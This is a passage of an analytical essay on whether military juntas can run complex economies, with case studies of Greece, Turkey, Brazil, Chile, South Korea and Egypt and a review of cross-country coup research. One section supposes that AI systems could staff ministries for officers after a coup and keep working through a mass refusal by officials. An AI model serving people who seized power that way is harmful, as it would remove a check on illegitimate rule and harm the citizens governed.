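The same figures suggest that much of the growth did not depend on the officers. Growth was slightly slower than before the coup, and the new industries that led it dated from the early 1960s. Greece also relied on income from abroad. Exports paid for only about a third of imports in both 1966 and 1971, and tourism, shipping and remittances from Greeks working abroad covered most of the rest. Remittances rose from $238 million to $457 million in five years, much faster than the number of workers abroad, because wages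 were rising quickly in West Germany and its neighbours.

This left Greece financially vulnerable. By 1971 the trade deficit had reached $1.3 billion, and the central bank's reserves, though a record $525 million, would have covered that deficit for less than five months. The CIA considered the balance of payments the main threat to growth but judged that Greece would probably avoid trouble.

### Whether the colonels changed economic policy

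Historians disagree about how far the colonels were responsible for the economic record. Andreas Kakridis, in a chapter on their economic policy in Othon Anastasakis and Katerina Lagos's edited volume on the dictatorship, stresses continuity with the years before the coup. Alogoskoufis also sees continuity in the main lines of policy, writing that the colonels promised radical change but had no workable alternative to their predecessors' policies. Psalidopoulos (2014), in *Διλήμματα και προτεραιότητες της οικονομικής πολιτικής*, a study of Greek economic policy in the 1970s, argues instead that policy changed considerably from that of 1955 to 1967, most of all in credit policy.

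The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change. A government can keep the same aims, such as industrial growth through private investment, but become less careful about how fast credit and spending grow. Alogoskoufis's own account fits this description. The regime never won legitimacy, so it depended on public tolerance, and in trying to keep that tolerance it gradually let the economy overheat.

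If the colonels merely continued earlier policies, their good years show that a trained civil service and an established central bank can keep working under officers, at least for a while, but not that officers are good at economic policy. If the colonels loosened credit, they share the blame for the inflation that followed.

Pantelouris (1975) was harsher, arguing in a thesis on the Greek monetary authorities that the structure of the economy had not improved much since the 1950s and that growth had brought increasingly uneven development. The first claim seems too severe, given the rise in manufactured exports.

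### The inflation of 1973 and 1974

Consumer prices, which had risen by about 3% in 1971, rose by roughly 15% in 1973 and 27% in 1974. Oil was part of the reason, since its price quadrupled after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 and Greek industry used a lot of energy. But oil cannot have started the inflation, because Pantelouris dates the largest price increases since the Second World War from September 1973, a month before the embargo. Pantelouris blames accumulated mismanagement and the international monetary crisis.

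That crisis reached Greece through its exchange rate. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, governments fixed the world's main currencies to the dollar. The system broke down between 1971 and early 1973, and the dollar lost value against the currencies of Western Europe. The Greek government kept the drachma fixed to the dollar, so the drachma lost value too. If the dollar falls by 10% against the German mark, a German machine becomes about 11% more expensive in Greece (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), even if its price in Germany stays the same. The cheaper drachma also encouraged foreigners to buy Greek goods, which added to demand in an already overheating economy.

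Alogoskoufis blames the dictatorship for expanding demand too fast and mishandling the end of fixed exchange rates. He notes that inflation rose far more in Greece than abroad. In the industrial countries as a group, prices rose by about 8% in 1973 and 13% in 1974. Most of those countries also imported their oil, so oil alone can hardly explain why Greek inflation was about twice as high. In the second half of 1973, the government restricted demand sharply to control prices. The sudden fall in demand coincided with a world recession, and Greek output shrank by about 6% in 1974.

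This is better evidence of military incompetence than anything in the Argentine record, because a colonel rather than a civilian economist supervised policy for most of the period. An experienced central banker might have cut the link to the dollar sooner. But the other error, letting demand grow too fast to keep the public quiet, does not seem to have come from ignorance, since elected governments do the same before elections even though their economists warn them against it.

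Alogoskoufis finds that Greece's economic performance deteriorated sharply under democracy after 1974. He attributes this mainly to the failures of the new political system and less to worse conditions abroad. Anyone who argues that Greek officers governed badly because they were officers has to explain why their civilian successors, who could appoint any economist in the country, had a worse record over a longer period.

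### The fall of the colonels

The colonels had said they would restore parliamentary government once Greece met certain conditions. According to the CIA, one was a per capita income of $1,100, which Greece had reached by October 1972. The agency's analysts did not believe that this economic success would lead the officers to give up power, and expected a military-backed government for some years to come.

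Papadopoulos tried to give his regime a civilian façade in 1973. That summer, after a failed naval mutiny, he abolished the monarchy and made himself president, with control over defence, foreign policy and public order. In October he appointed a civilian prime minister, Spyros Markezinis, to prepare elections. Markezinis had successfully devalued the drachma as a minister twenty years earlier, so he brought economic experience to the government when prices were rising out of control.

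In November students occupied the Technical University of Athens under the slogan "bread, education, freedom", and other citizens joined them. Alogoskoufis links the uprising to the economy, arguing that much of the population had tolerated the dictatorship while times were good and that opposition flared up when they got worse. The army sent in tanks on 17 November, and at least two dozen people died in the repression.

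The uprising strengthened those who had opposed Papadopoulos's opening from the start. Eight days later Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannides, who commanded the military police, overthrew Papadopoulos, cancelled the elections and installed a general, Phaedon Gizikis, as president, while keeping the real power himself. If economic trouble contributed to the uprising, it first led to a stricter military government rather than the officers' departure.

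The regime lasted another eight months, through accelerating inflation and the start of the recession, and then collapsed within about a week over Cyprus. Cyprus was an independent republic with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, and many Greek nationalists wanted to unite it with Greece. On 15 July 1974 Cypriot troops under Greek officers overthrew its president, Archbishop Makarios, with Ioannides's connivance. Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece now faced a war with a larger neighbour. The government ordered a general mobilization, but it was chaotic and the army was not ready.

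On 23 July Gizikis called a meeting of the service chiefs and the leading politicians from before the coup. They invited Constantine Karamanlis, a former conservative prime minister, to return from Paris, and he took office early the next morning. The service chiefs kept their army but did not negotiate protection for the junta. In 1975 a court sentenced Papadopoulos, Makarezos and a third leader, Stylianos Pattakos, to death, but the government commuted their sentences to life imprisonment.

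The Greek case supports the claim that officers can make serious economic mistakes, and gives some support to the idea that a regime can lose the tolerance it depends on through such mistakes. It does not support the claim that the officers' inability to run the economy drove them from power. They responded to inflation and protest by replacing one soldier with another, and the service chiefs turned to civilians when staying in government meant fighting a war they expected to lose. A healthier economy would not obviously have saved Ioannides that week, but it might have mattered earlier. Without the inflation, Papadopoulos's controlled political opening might have survived, and Greece might have had a partly civilian government when the Cyprus crisis began.

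### Turkey's planners and the interventions of 1960 and 1971

Turkey's officers saw themselves as guardians of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, himself a general, had founded in 1923. When they intervened, they usually meant to correct civilian politics and then return power to civilians. In May 1960 a group of them overthrew the elected government of Adnan Menderes, which had been using troops and courts against the opposition. His government had also spent freely through the 1950s, run out of foreign currency, and had to devalue the lira in 1958.

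The officers chose to leave economic management to civilians. In September 1960 they set up the State Planning Organization, whose civilian economists would write five-year plans for governments to carry out, and the 1961 constitution made planning a duty of the state. The officers were trying to protect expert planning from politicians' day-to-day bargaining, but the arrangement soon ran into the problem that Janowitz described. In 1962, after civilians had returned to power, the leading planners resigned because the government, which decided who would pay for the plan, would not adopt the taxes they thought it required.

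The officers left quickly, mainly for their own reasons. General Cemal Gürsel, their leader, had promised elections from the beginning. Some younger members of the ruling committee wanted to stay for years and remake society, and in November 1960 the majority expelled fourteen of them and sent them to posts abroad. Elections followed in October 1961, seventeen months after the coup. Gürsel became president, the remaining committee members became senators for life, and a new National Security Council gave the commanders a regular means of advising the cabinet. The economy was sluggish in those months, but the officers had hardly been in power long enough for it to discredit them.

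In March 1971 Turkey's commanders issued a memorandum in which they demanded a strong government capable of reform and threatened to take over if they did not get one. The prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, resigned, but the commanders did not take office. Nihat Erim, a politician acceptable to them, formed a cabinet that included many technocrats. Atilla Karaosmanoğlu, a founder of the State Planning Organization, took charge of the economy.

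He and ten other reforming ministers resigned before the end of the year. DİSK, a left-wing trade union confederation, says that the officers had wanted to appear progressive, and that the reformers left when the persecution of the left showed that the appearance was false. The army had targeted DİSK, so it is not a neutral source. But conservative parties still held the majority in parliament and also disliked the reformers' plans, so technocrats without votes or the officers' firm support could achieve little.

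The episode is a weak test of whether officers can run an economy, because these officers never ran one. A devaluation in 1970 and money from Turks working in West Germany had also eased the shortage of foreign currency. The commanders' influence declined in 1973, when parliament refused to elect their candidate for president, the former chief of the general staff, and the commanders accepted the result.

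### The January programme and the coup of 1980

By the end of the 1970s Turkey was in a much deeper crisis. The government could not pay for enough oil or repay its foreign debts on time, and prices were doubling within a year. Left-wing and right-wing gangs were killing thousands of people. Demirel, again prime minister and leading a minority government, put his undersecretary Turgut Özal in charge of the economy. Özal was an engineer who had run the State Planning Organization in the late 1960s and then worked at the World Bank.

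The programme that Özal designed and Demirel announced on 24 January 1980 raised the price of a dollar from 47 lira to 70. Exporters now received about 49% more lira for each dollar they earned, which gave them a strong reason to sell abroad. The programme also ended most price controls and let state enterprises charge much more for their goods. This pushed prices up at first, but it was meant to lower inflation in the longer run. State enterprises had been selling below cost, and the central bank had been creating money to cover their losses, so higher prices removed a reason to create money. In July the government let banks set their own interest rates.

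The programme depended on unpopular measures that Demirel's government could not be sure of imposing. International Viewpoint's *The World Bank's support of the dictatorship in Turkey (1980-1983)*, a critical left-wing account, lists union resistance, street violence and hard bargaining by an Islamist party whose votes Demirel needed.

On 12 September 1980 the chief of the general staff, General Kenan Evren, and the four service commanders under him seized power. They dissolved parliament and detained Demirel, but kept his economic programme and promoted its author to deputy prime minister. They raised the prices of oil, sugar and fertilizer almost at once to show that they would continue the austerity, according to *Generals tighten grip after initial success*, a newspaper report from that month in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

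They had several reasons to keep Özal. None of them knew much about economics, and he had the only complete programme. He also had good relations with foreign lenders. The CIA's *Turkey*, an analysis written soon after the coup, explains that foreign aid was keeping the economy afloat and that much of this aid depended on Turkey meeting the conditions of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills. The analysis estimates that Turkey would need at least two more years of emergency aid, even if it kept strictly to the programme.

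The lenders' conditions probably also protected Özal from the officers. A general who overruled him on the exchange rate or the price of fertilizer risked losing the next loan. The Turkish commanders also had a clear hierarchy under Evren, so a minister with his support did not need to negotiate with the navy. Argentina's economic team had faced three services with separate vetoes and, for most of its time, had no lenders' conditions to protect it.

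### Recovery and the crash of the money brokers

The first results were impressive. MERIP's *Turkey's Economy Under the Generals* (1984), drawing on an *Economist* report on the first anniversary of the coup, says that inflation fell from over 100% to under 40% and exports rose by 62%, despite a world recession. The US Library of Congress's Country Studies series puts inflation in 1982 at 30%. Output, which had fallen in 1980, grew by about 5% in 1981.

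Some of the fall in inflation would have come without the generals. *Generals tighten grip after initial success* reports that by September 1980 monthly inflation had already dropped from 29.2%, a rate apparently reached just after the January price rises. That jump stays in the annual figure for twelve months and then drops out. If prices double over a year that includes it, they rise 55% over the other eleven months (2 ÷ 1.292 = 1.55). On this rough calculation, most of the fall in annual inflation from over 100% to under 40% came from a deliberate one-off increase dropping out of the figure, and the rest came from slower inflation in the other months.

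The army banned strikes, suspended DİSK and arrested its leaders, and set wages through an official board. With no parliament to defeat the budget and no unions to resist falling real wages, Özal could apply measures that Demirel had found difficult. Workers bore a large part of the cost. The officers suppressed the people most likely to stop the programme, but a civilian supplied it and foreign lenders financed it, so the recovery is not good evidence that officers can manage an economy.

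Özal's policy had a serious flaw in finance, as Argentina's did. When the government freed interest rates in 1980, the large banks agreed to limit what they paid savers. Hundreds of barely regulated money brokers offered more. They invested the savings in bank certificates and other securities that often earned less than the brokers had promised. Suppose a broker promises 4% a month and earns 3%. After a year, it owes 160 lira for every 100 lira deposited but has only 143 lira. Once new deposits no longer cover the gap, the broker collapses.

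The largest broker, Kastelli, collapsed in the summer of 1982, and many others failed with it. According to Country Studies, critics inside the government already thought Özal's strict control of money and his faith in markets contradicted Kemalism, Atatürk's doctrine, which gave the state a leading role in industry. The crash gave them an opportunity to push him out, and the generals forced him to resign in July.

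The officers did not abandon Özal's policy. *12 Eylül askeri müdahalesi ve ekonomi politikaları*, a Turkish thesis on the economics of the coup, counts the broker crisis among the failures of 1982 but finds that policy then continued as planned, with worse results in 1983. When savers were angry, the officers could dismiss an expert in a day, and Özal had no means of resisting. But they had no programme to replace his, and the lenders would probably not have funded one.

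### A planned exit on the generals' terms

Evren said on the day of the coup that the army would return power to civilians after repairing the political system. At the end of 1981 he announced a timetable, with a referendum on a new constitution in late 1982 and elections about a year later. He announced it while the economy was improving, about six months before Kastelli failed, so the crash cannot have caused the decision to leave. The generals kept to the timetable through the crash and the weaker year that followed. Western European governments were pressing for elections, which may have influenced the date.

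The officers had always intended to leave office, but they wanted to restrict what elected politicians could do afterwards. Voters approved the constitution in November 1982, after the generals had banned criticism of it, and the same vote made Evren president for seven years. The other four members of the junta became his advisory council for six years. The constitution required the cabinet to give priority to the recommendations of the National Security Council, where the commanders sat with senior ministers. The constitution also protected the members of the junta from prosecution and barred the leaders of the old parties from politics for ten years.

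The generals also decided who could stand in the election of November 1983. They allowed three parties, including Özal's new Motherland Party, and favoured the one founded by a retired general, Turgut Sunalp. According to *A New Leader in Turkish Politics After September 12, 1980* (Âşık, 2020), Özal's earlier attempts to enter politics had failed, and the coup gave him an opening by removing the established leaders. Two days before the vote, Evren gave a broadcast that most listeners took as a warning against Özal. The Motherland Party won about 45% of the vote and a majority of seats, while Sunalp's party came third.

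The generals accepted this. An encyclopedia entry, *Turgut Özal*, attributes his victory to the exclusion of his main rivals, and says that the army continued to rule the country under laws the junta had passed while Özal concentrated on the economy. Exports and foreign debt both kept growing under his government. The arrangement resembled the one from 1980 to 1982, except that Özal now had voters' support and the officers could no longer simply dismiss him.

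That outcome bears on the fear that officers who rely on outside experts will lose power to them. Özal took very little power from the generals while they governed, since he had no party and no troops. But his work for them made him famous as the man who had ended the shortages, and he used that reputation to defeat their candidate. A Turkish officer looking back in 1984 might have concluded that employing a technocrat is safe as long as no election will follow.

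Turkey gives almost no support to the claim that juntas leave because they cannot run the economy. In 1961 and 1983 the officers left roughly when they had said they would, and in 1971 they never took over the government. When they left in 1983, inflation was lower and exports were higher than when they took power. Turkish officers may still have planned short interventions because they doubted that they could run the country for long. The generals' dependence on Özal and foreign lenders fits that explanation, but their belief that an army should guard the state rather than govern it would also explain the short interventions. They kept a veto over security policy and left the economy to civilians, which suggests that they valued control over security most. It does not show whether they thought the economy was too difficult to run or not worth controlling.

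## Military governments that used civilian experts and lasted

Turkey's generals always meant to leave, so their three years in office do not show whether officers can govern for long with the help of civilian experts. Brazil's officers governed for 21 years and Chile's for more than 16. In South Korea, General Park Chung-hee ruled for 18 years after seizing power in 1961. The last three governments all gave civilian economists wide authority and had years of very fast growth, which makes them the strongest evidence against the claim that armies cannot govern complex economies. They also had severe crises, some of which their economists helped cause.

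### Bureaucratic authoritarianism

The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell had Brazil and an earlier Argentine military government in mind when he wrote *Modernization and Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism* (1973). He used the term "bureaucratic authoritarianism" for a government in which the armed forces rule as an institution and delegate economic policy to conservative technocrats. Geddes and colleagues explain that such a government also treats left-wing subversion at home, rather than a foreign enemy, as the main threat to national security.

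O'Donnell thought industrialization made this kind of government more likely in developing countries. Industry draws people into cities, unions and parties, where they press for higher wages and more public spending. Investors want policies that such voters tend to reject. Industry also creates many more jobs for economists, engineers and managers. Some of these experts come to think the country would run better without pressure from voters, and find that senior officers agree. When the conflict becomes severe, these experts support a coup.

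Finer expected a complex economy to make an army depend on civilians who would withhold their help. But O'Donnell thought such an economy also produced civilians who wanted the army to take over, because elected governments would not carry out the policies these civilians favored.

In *Military Rule in Latin America* (1989), Karen Remmer tested the theory by comparing all the region's military dictatorships. She found that officers had shared power among themselves in countries at every level of economic development and had not always chosen conservative policies. For example, the officers who ruled Peru from 1968 to 1980 broke up large estates and nationalized foreign companies.

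Remmer disputes O'Donnell's account of why such regimes arise, but she does not dispute that officers and technocrats can work together. Her finding is also hard to reconcile with Finer's argument, since it suggests that a more complex economy did not keep Latin American officers out of government. However, even the region's richest countries were much poorer than Western Europe, so the comparison cannot show what would happen in the most advanced economies.

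### Brazil: fast growth on foreign loans

Brazilian officers knew their economists before they took power. From 1949 the armed forces' Higher War College taught senior officers alongside civilian officials and businessmen, and economic development was part of the course. Roberto Campos, an economist and diplomat, lectured at the college. After the 1964 coup, the new president, General Humberto Castelo Branco, made him planning minister.

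Campos and the finance minister, Octávio Bulhões, inherited inflation of about 90% a year. They raised taxes, held down wages, founded a central bank and linked government bonds to the price level so that savers would lend to the state again. Inflation had fallen below 30% by 1967. Businesses that could not get credit and officers who wanted faster growth disliked the programme, and the two ministers depended on Castelo Branco's support. His successor, General Artur da Costa e Silva, replaced them.

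The new finance minister, Antônio Delfim Netto, was a professor of economics from São Paulo who favoured easier credit. In December 1968 the officers closed Congress and let the president legislate by decree, so Delfim could change taxes, interest rates and subsidies without legislative approval. He devalued the currency often and in small steps, so exporters did not suffer as they later did in Argentina. Output grew by about 11% a year from 1968 to 1973, or almost 90% in total. The government suppressed strikes, and the incomes of the rich grew much faster than those of the poor.

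Brazil imported about four-fifths of its oil, so the price rise of late 1973 hit it hard. General Ernesto Geisel, who became president a few months later, had previously headed the state oil company and took a close interest in economic policy. His government chose to keep the economy growing and borrowed abroad to build dams, steelworks and petrochemical plants. Growth averaged nearly 7% a year under Geisel, but foreign debt rose from about $13 billion at the end of 1973 to $50 billion at the end of 1979.

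Much of this debt carried interest rates that moved with the market, so when American rates jumped from late 1979, the cost of both old and new loans rose. A rise of five percentage points on $30 billion of such loans adds $1.5 billion a year in interest, about a tenth of what Brazil earned from exports in 1979.

Mário Henrique Simonsen, an economist and that year's planning minister, wanted to slow the economy before the debt became unmanageable. Other ministers and many businessmen opposed him, and the new president, General João Figueiredo, did not give him enough support. He resigned in August. Delfim took his place and promised more growth. Output fell by about 4% in 1981 and by 3% in 1983, after foreign banks stopped lending and the government turned to the International Monetary Fund. Inflation passed 200% a year, more than twice the rate the officers had inherited.

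Geisel started to relax the dictatorship in 1974, when the economy was still growing fast, so the debt crisis did not begin the officers' withdrawal. The crisis probably did weaken their control over how the withdrawal ended. The officers' party split over the succession, and in January 1985 an electoral college they had designed chose an opposition politician as president.

### Chile: two deep recessions

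Chile's economists had a programme ready before the coup of September 1973. Under an agreement made in the 1950s, around a hundred Chileans studied economics at the University of Chicago, and many returned to teach at the Catholic University in Santiago. During Salvador Allende's socialist government, some of these "Chicago boys" and their colleagues wrote a long plan for freeing prices, opening trade and selling state firms. They had contacts in the navy, which received copies around the time of the coup. When the four members of the junta divided up the work of government, the navy's commander took charge of the economy.

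The economists were only advisers at first, under ministers who preferred gradual change. Inflation had exceeded 500% in 1973 and was still above 300% in early 1975, when copper prices were low and oil was expensive. In April 1975 General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander and by then president, gave the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, authority over the other economic ministries. He also made Sergio de Castro, the leading figure among the Chicago-trained economists, minister of the economy. They cut public spending sharply. Output fell by about 13% that year.

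Chacha and Powell (2016), in *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, cite figures showing that Chile's output per person fell by roughly a quarter, from about $6,500 in 1972 to $4,800 in 1975. They note that it regained its earlier level only after copper prices doubled between 1978 and 1980. They also consider Chile too unusual to generalize from, because civilians wrote its programme before the coup and had American help. They quote a US Senate report that CIA collaborators helped prepare the first overall plan. This weakens the case for officers as economic managers, but not the case that they can rule an industrializing country by adopting someone else's programme.

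The economists needed a protector because much of the Chilean business community and some officers opposed them. Tariff cuts bankrupted many firms whose owners had welcomed the coup. Geddes and colleagues describe Pinochet as a defender of capitalism in general who neither consulted nor cared about Chile's existing capitalists. The air force commander, General Gustavo Leigh, disliked the free-market programme and Pinochet's growing personal power, and Pinochet removed him from the junta in 1978.

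Pinochet could do this because he stayed on active duty and so controlled promotions and retirements in the army for 16 years. Remmer thought this gave him a highly loyal force within a few years. In Argentina, President Videla supported his economy minister just as firmly but could not overrule the navy. Chile's officers did limit the economists' control, however. The state kept its largest copper mines, and the armed forces received a fixed share of copper export revenue.

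The economists largely caused the second recession themselves. In June 1979 de Castro, now finance minister, fixed the exchange rate at 39 pesos to the dollar to bring inflation down. Inflation fell below 10% by 1981, but too slowly to keep the peso from becoming badly overvalued, as Argentina's currency had. The decline was slow partly because the law required most wages to rise at least as fast as past inflation. Private firms and banks borrowed heavily abroad, and the government assumed they would bear their own losses.

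Pinochet dismissed de Castro in April 1982, and the government devalued in June, which immediately raised the cost of dollar debts. Output fell by more than a tenth that year, and unemployment reached about 30% of the workforce, counting people on emergency work schemes. In January 1983 the government took over the country's two largest private banks, despite its commitment to free markets.

Monthly mass protests began that May. Pinochet used troops against them and let other ministers raise tariffs for a time. In 1985 he appointed Hernán Büchi, a more pragmatic free-market technocrat, as finance minister, and growth averaged more than 6% a year for the rest of the decade. The officers had stayed in power through the worst slump since the 1930s. Pinochet lost a referendum on his continued rule in October 1988, when the economy was growing by about 7%, and handed over the presidency in March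 1990 while remaining head of the army.

Security forces killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people under Pinochet, and the junta banned parties and crushed the unions. An elected government could hardly have put Chileans through two severe recessions and kept following the same economists' ideas. Repression gave the economists time to correct their mistakes, but it also removed the people who might have forced them to do so sooner.

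### South Korea: economists under one general

South Korea's officers rushed an early economic reform, and it failed. In June 1962 they replaced the currency without warning and froze bank deposits, hoping to find hidden savings to direct into industry. They found little, and business nearly stopped. The United States, whose aid kept the government solvent, pressed them to release the deposits within weeks.

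The Economic Planning Board, which they had founded in July 1961, served them much better. It drew up five-year plans and controlled both the budget and foreign borrowing, so its economists could refuse money to other ministries. Park retired from the army in 1963, narrowly won a presidential election, and raised the head of the board to deputy prime minister. In the next two years the government halved the value of the currency and let banks pay savers interest above inflation.

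Park chaired a monthly meeting on exports, where officials and businessmen had to explain any missed targets. The state owned most of the banks and gave cheap loans to firms that exported more. Exports rose from about $55 million in 1962 to $15 billion in 1979, and output grew by around 9% a year. Park's government also benefited from earlier land reform, widespread schooling, access to the American market, and Vietnam War contracts.

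Other officers had little chance to interfere, because Park had rival security services watching the army and each other. Kim Chung-yum, a former central bank official, was Park's chief of staff from 1969 to 1978, which gave economists a direct route to the president. Some officers also became capable managers. Park Tae-joon, a retired general, built the state steel company into one of the most efficient in the world, which fits Janowitz's view that officers can run an individual plant.

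The president could still overrule the economists when he cared enough. In 1973 he began a drive to build steel, shipbuilding, chemical and machinery industries, partly so that South Korea could make its own weapons. A small team in his office, led by an engineer, ran the programme and bypassed planners who thought it too expensive. It created industries that later did very well, but also led to idle factories, heavy debts and inflation of 18% by 1979.

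That April, the government adopted a programme to restrain prices. In October, after riots in two southern cities, the head of Park's intelligence service shot him dead. Output shrank in 1980 and inflation approached 30%, amid political turmoil, a failed harvest and another rise in oil prices. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power after Park's death, relied heavily on the economist Kim Jae-ik, and inflation fell below 5% by 1983.

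South Korea in 1961 was a poor farming country, well within what Finer thought an army could administer. By 1979 it was exporting ships and steel. The officers governed while an advanced economy developed, so they had nearly two decades to build a civil service that could manage it. A junta that took over a rich country today would not have that time, so it would have to keep the existing officials at work or find a substitute for them.

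### Egypt in 2026

Egypt is a current case. The army removed an elected president in July 2013, and the defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president a year later. *The Second Republic* (Sayigh, 2025) describes a president with enormous powers who governs within a "military guardianship". Sisi is therefore hard to classify as either a strongman or the head of a military regime.

Chacha and Powell used Egypt as evidence that armies manage modern economies badly. Foreign investors had sued its government so often that by mid-2015 it ranked fourth in the world for such claims, and by the time they wrote, economists expected a second devaluation within a year. They thought this especially telling because Egypt's army had long run farms, tourist businesses and factories, and so should have been better prepared than most. The number of lawsuits is weaker evidence because several of the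 disputes began before the coup, but the currency trouble was real and later returned.

For about a year before March 2024, Egypt's central bank held the price of a dollar at around 31 pounds. It let the market set the price after an Abu Dhabi state fund agreed to put $35 billion into the country, mostly to develop a stretch of the Mediterranean coast. Within days a dollar rose to about 50 pounds. Chatham House's *Why Egypt's improved economic outlook is mostly down to luck, not skill* (2024) doubted that the government would keep up its reforms.

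The Iran war of 2026 tested Egypt's economy by raising the cost of imported energy and food. About $10 billion left the country after the war began, according to the Middle East Institute's *Battered but still standing*, but Egyptian banks were far stronger than in the 2022 crisis. In January 2026 they held about $30 billion more in foreign assets than they owed abroad, whereas in 2022 they had owed more than they held.

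This time the central bank let the pound fall early. Brooks (2026), in *Egypt gets it right*, contrasts this with earlier shocks, when the bank defended the pound until its reserves ran low and a much larger devaluation followed. In October the pound was at a record low of 55.35 to the dollar, and the bank's governor, Hassan Abdalla, reaffirmed the flexible rate (Egypt Independent, *CBE Governor explains reasons for Egyptian pound's historic drop against US dollar*, 2026).

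Lubin (2026), in *'Authoritarianomics' in Turkey and Egypt*, credits Egypt's exchange-rate policy with a boom in foreign investment and writes that Turkey's attempt to hold the lira steady threatened its competitiveness. The Egyptian opposition site Egypt Window (2026) adds, in a summary of the article, that Egypt's reserves rose and that both governments had put experts in charge. In Egypt these were Abdalla, a career banker, and the finance minister, Ahmed Kouchouk. Turkey's government is civilian and its economic team is well regarded, yet it chose the riskier exchange-rate policy. Having officers at the top evidently does not determine whether a country gets this decision right.

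Foreign lenders also supported Abdalla and Kouchouk, as they had Özal. TIMEP's *A Decade with the IMF* (2026) counts five IMF programmes in Egypt since 2016, worth nearly $30 billion. The latest ends in December 2026.

The army's own part of the economy looks much worse. *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (Sayigh 2026) reports that Sisi gave officers more and more economic work, partly because he believed they were more skilled administrators, more disciplined and more loyal. Since about 2020, the favoured military agencies have made money mainly by leasing state-owned city land and desert to private investors. About a hundred military companies in manufacturing, retail, mining and services continue as before, and Sayigh considers them mainly a way to reward officers.

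Some of the land and farming projects succeeded at first, but Sayigh doubts that their benefits exceed their costs. The agencies keep expanding whether or not their projects are viable, because the president needs them to keep the army loyal. Foreign borrowing pays for much of this expansion. More skilled managers would not fix this, because a company set up to reward retired generals can serve that purpose while losing money.

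The IMF has been trying to shrink this part of the state. In April 2025 the government announced that it would sell stakes in military-owned companies to meet the terms of its IMF loan, according to The Middle East Observer's *Egypt's Sovereign Wealth Fund to Drive Privatization of Military Assets* (2025). Eighteen months later the IMF was still urging the government to speed up reforms that would reduce the state's economic role, the Arabic-language broadcaster Alhurra (2026) reported.

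The civilian ministries bear the debts. Interest takes 46.6% of planned spending in Egypt's 2026/27 budget and almost 60% of expected revenue, as Naguib and Saher (2026) show in *How debt swallowed Egypt's budget & is there a way out?*. Interest payments are about 3.6 times what the government has allotted to health and education together. Yet the finance ministry has been strict with the spending it controls. CaixaBank Research's *Arab Republic of Egypt* puts the budget surplus before interest at around 3% of national output, although inflation was still 14.9% in July 2026.

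Chacha and Powell's judgement therefore needs revising for monetary policy, which a civilian banker conducts, but holds up better for the land and companies that officers run themselves. Economic difficulties have not made the army give up power either. Sisi announced in October 2026 that he would step down in 2030. Aboudouh (2026), in *Why has Egypt's President Sisi said he will step down in 2030?*, notes that the plan includes a successor approved by the military.

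### What officers could already hire

Officers in all four countries obtained economic expertise without giving up control of the state. AI systems that could draft a budget or design a devaluation would therefore change little at the top of a military government. They would make advice cheaper, but earlier juntas already got it for a few dozen salaries.

AI's speed in supplying expertise could matter more. Chile's economists had been training for up to 17 years when the army seized power, and South Korea's planners learned their work over a decade in which the country could withstand some mistakes. Officers with access to capable AI systems might have a working economic staff within days of a coup, even if no sympathetic experts had prepared a programme.

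AI administration would probably differ most from civilian experts in scale. A small team can set an exchange rate, but assessing taxes, paying pensions and inspecting banks takes tens of thousands of people. The juntas described here mostly kept the staff they inherited. If AI systems could do a large part of that work, officers would depend less on whether ordinary officials came to work.

These governments already depended little on any one leading expert. When Simonsen resigned, Figueiredo immediately had a willing replacement, and Pinochet dismissed de Castro without losing the support of other free-market economists. One resignation rarely stops a government that can choose among rival experts, but thousands of officials who all refuse to work are much harder to replace. AI would help officers most during such a mass refusal, provided the systems kept working for whoever had seized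 the ministries.

AI advisers would still need a protector among the officers. Campos, Cauas and the Korean planners each got their authority from a general who had power over his colleagues, and they lost arguments when he preferred dams, arms factories or a more optimistic forecast. An AI system that recommended a recession to Figueiredo in 1979 would have been no more able than Simonsen to make him accept one.

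## What studies of many countries show about economies, coups and handovers

Seven countries (Argentina, Greece, Turkey, Brazil, Chile, South Korea and Egypt) are too few to show what usually happens when officers take over an economy, and most coups happen in poorer countries. Researchers have looked for general patterns in data on hundreds of coups. Their results bear on three questions about the competence deterrent that need separate evidence: whether military governments perform worse than civilian ones, whether complex economies make officers leave sooner, and whether such economies deter officers from seizing power.

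### Coups tend to follow bad years

Comparing a country's growth before and after a coup can mislead, because coups are more likely when the economy is already in trouble. Aya and Tucker (2026), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, counted 308 coup attempts from 1970 to 2023, of which 148 succeeded. In the countries where these occurred, output grew by 4.0% in an ordinary year, 2.7% in the year before an attempt, and just over 1% in the year of the attempt. Comparing the year of the attempt with an ordinary year would attribute the full drop of about three percentage points to the attempt, although growth had already fallen by 1.3 points the year before.

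Economic slumps probably help cause coups. According to *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a paper on coups in autocracies, a recession raises the chance of a coup attempt the following year by 47% on average. This is a relative increase, so a 4% annual risk would become about 6%. The paper's model assumes that nobody can directly observe an autocrat's policy choices, so the economy's recent performance is the best evidence of how well he governs.

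This selection problem can make officers look worse or better than they are. They may get the blame for a slump that would have continued under any government, or the credit for a recovery that was about to happen anyway. Turkey's generals, for example, got credit for a fall in inflation that was partly arithmetic.

Countries with coups also differ from others in lasting ways. In Aya and Tucker's data, average life expectancy was 56 years where a coup attempt occurred and 67 where none did. The countries with attempts had averaged about 1.6 coups in the previous decade, compared with 0.3 elsewhere. Such countries might grow slowly whoever governed them.

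### What coups do to growth

Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, compares successful coups with failed ones to address the selection problem. Countries where coups fail have often had much the same troubles as those where they succeed, and chance can decide the outcome. Spain's plotters gave up in 1981 soon after the king denounced them. In Chile in 1973, conspirators are said to have cut a loyal admiral's telephone lines and sabotaged his car. If success depends on events like these rather than on a country's economic prospects, later differences in growth between the two groups should be due to the coup.

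Meyersson studied coup attempts from 1955 to 2001 and measured the growth of income per person from the year before each attempt to ten years after it. In countries that had been democratic at some point in the previous five years, a successful coup lowered growth over the decade by about 14 percentage points, or 1.3 points a year. In other countries it raised growth by about 8 points, but that gain shrank, vanished or turned into a loss when Meyersson used other methods. The loss in democracies was much more consistent across methods. For all coups together, the effect was close to zero because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

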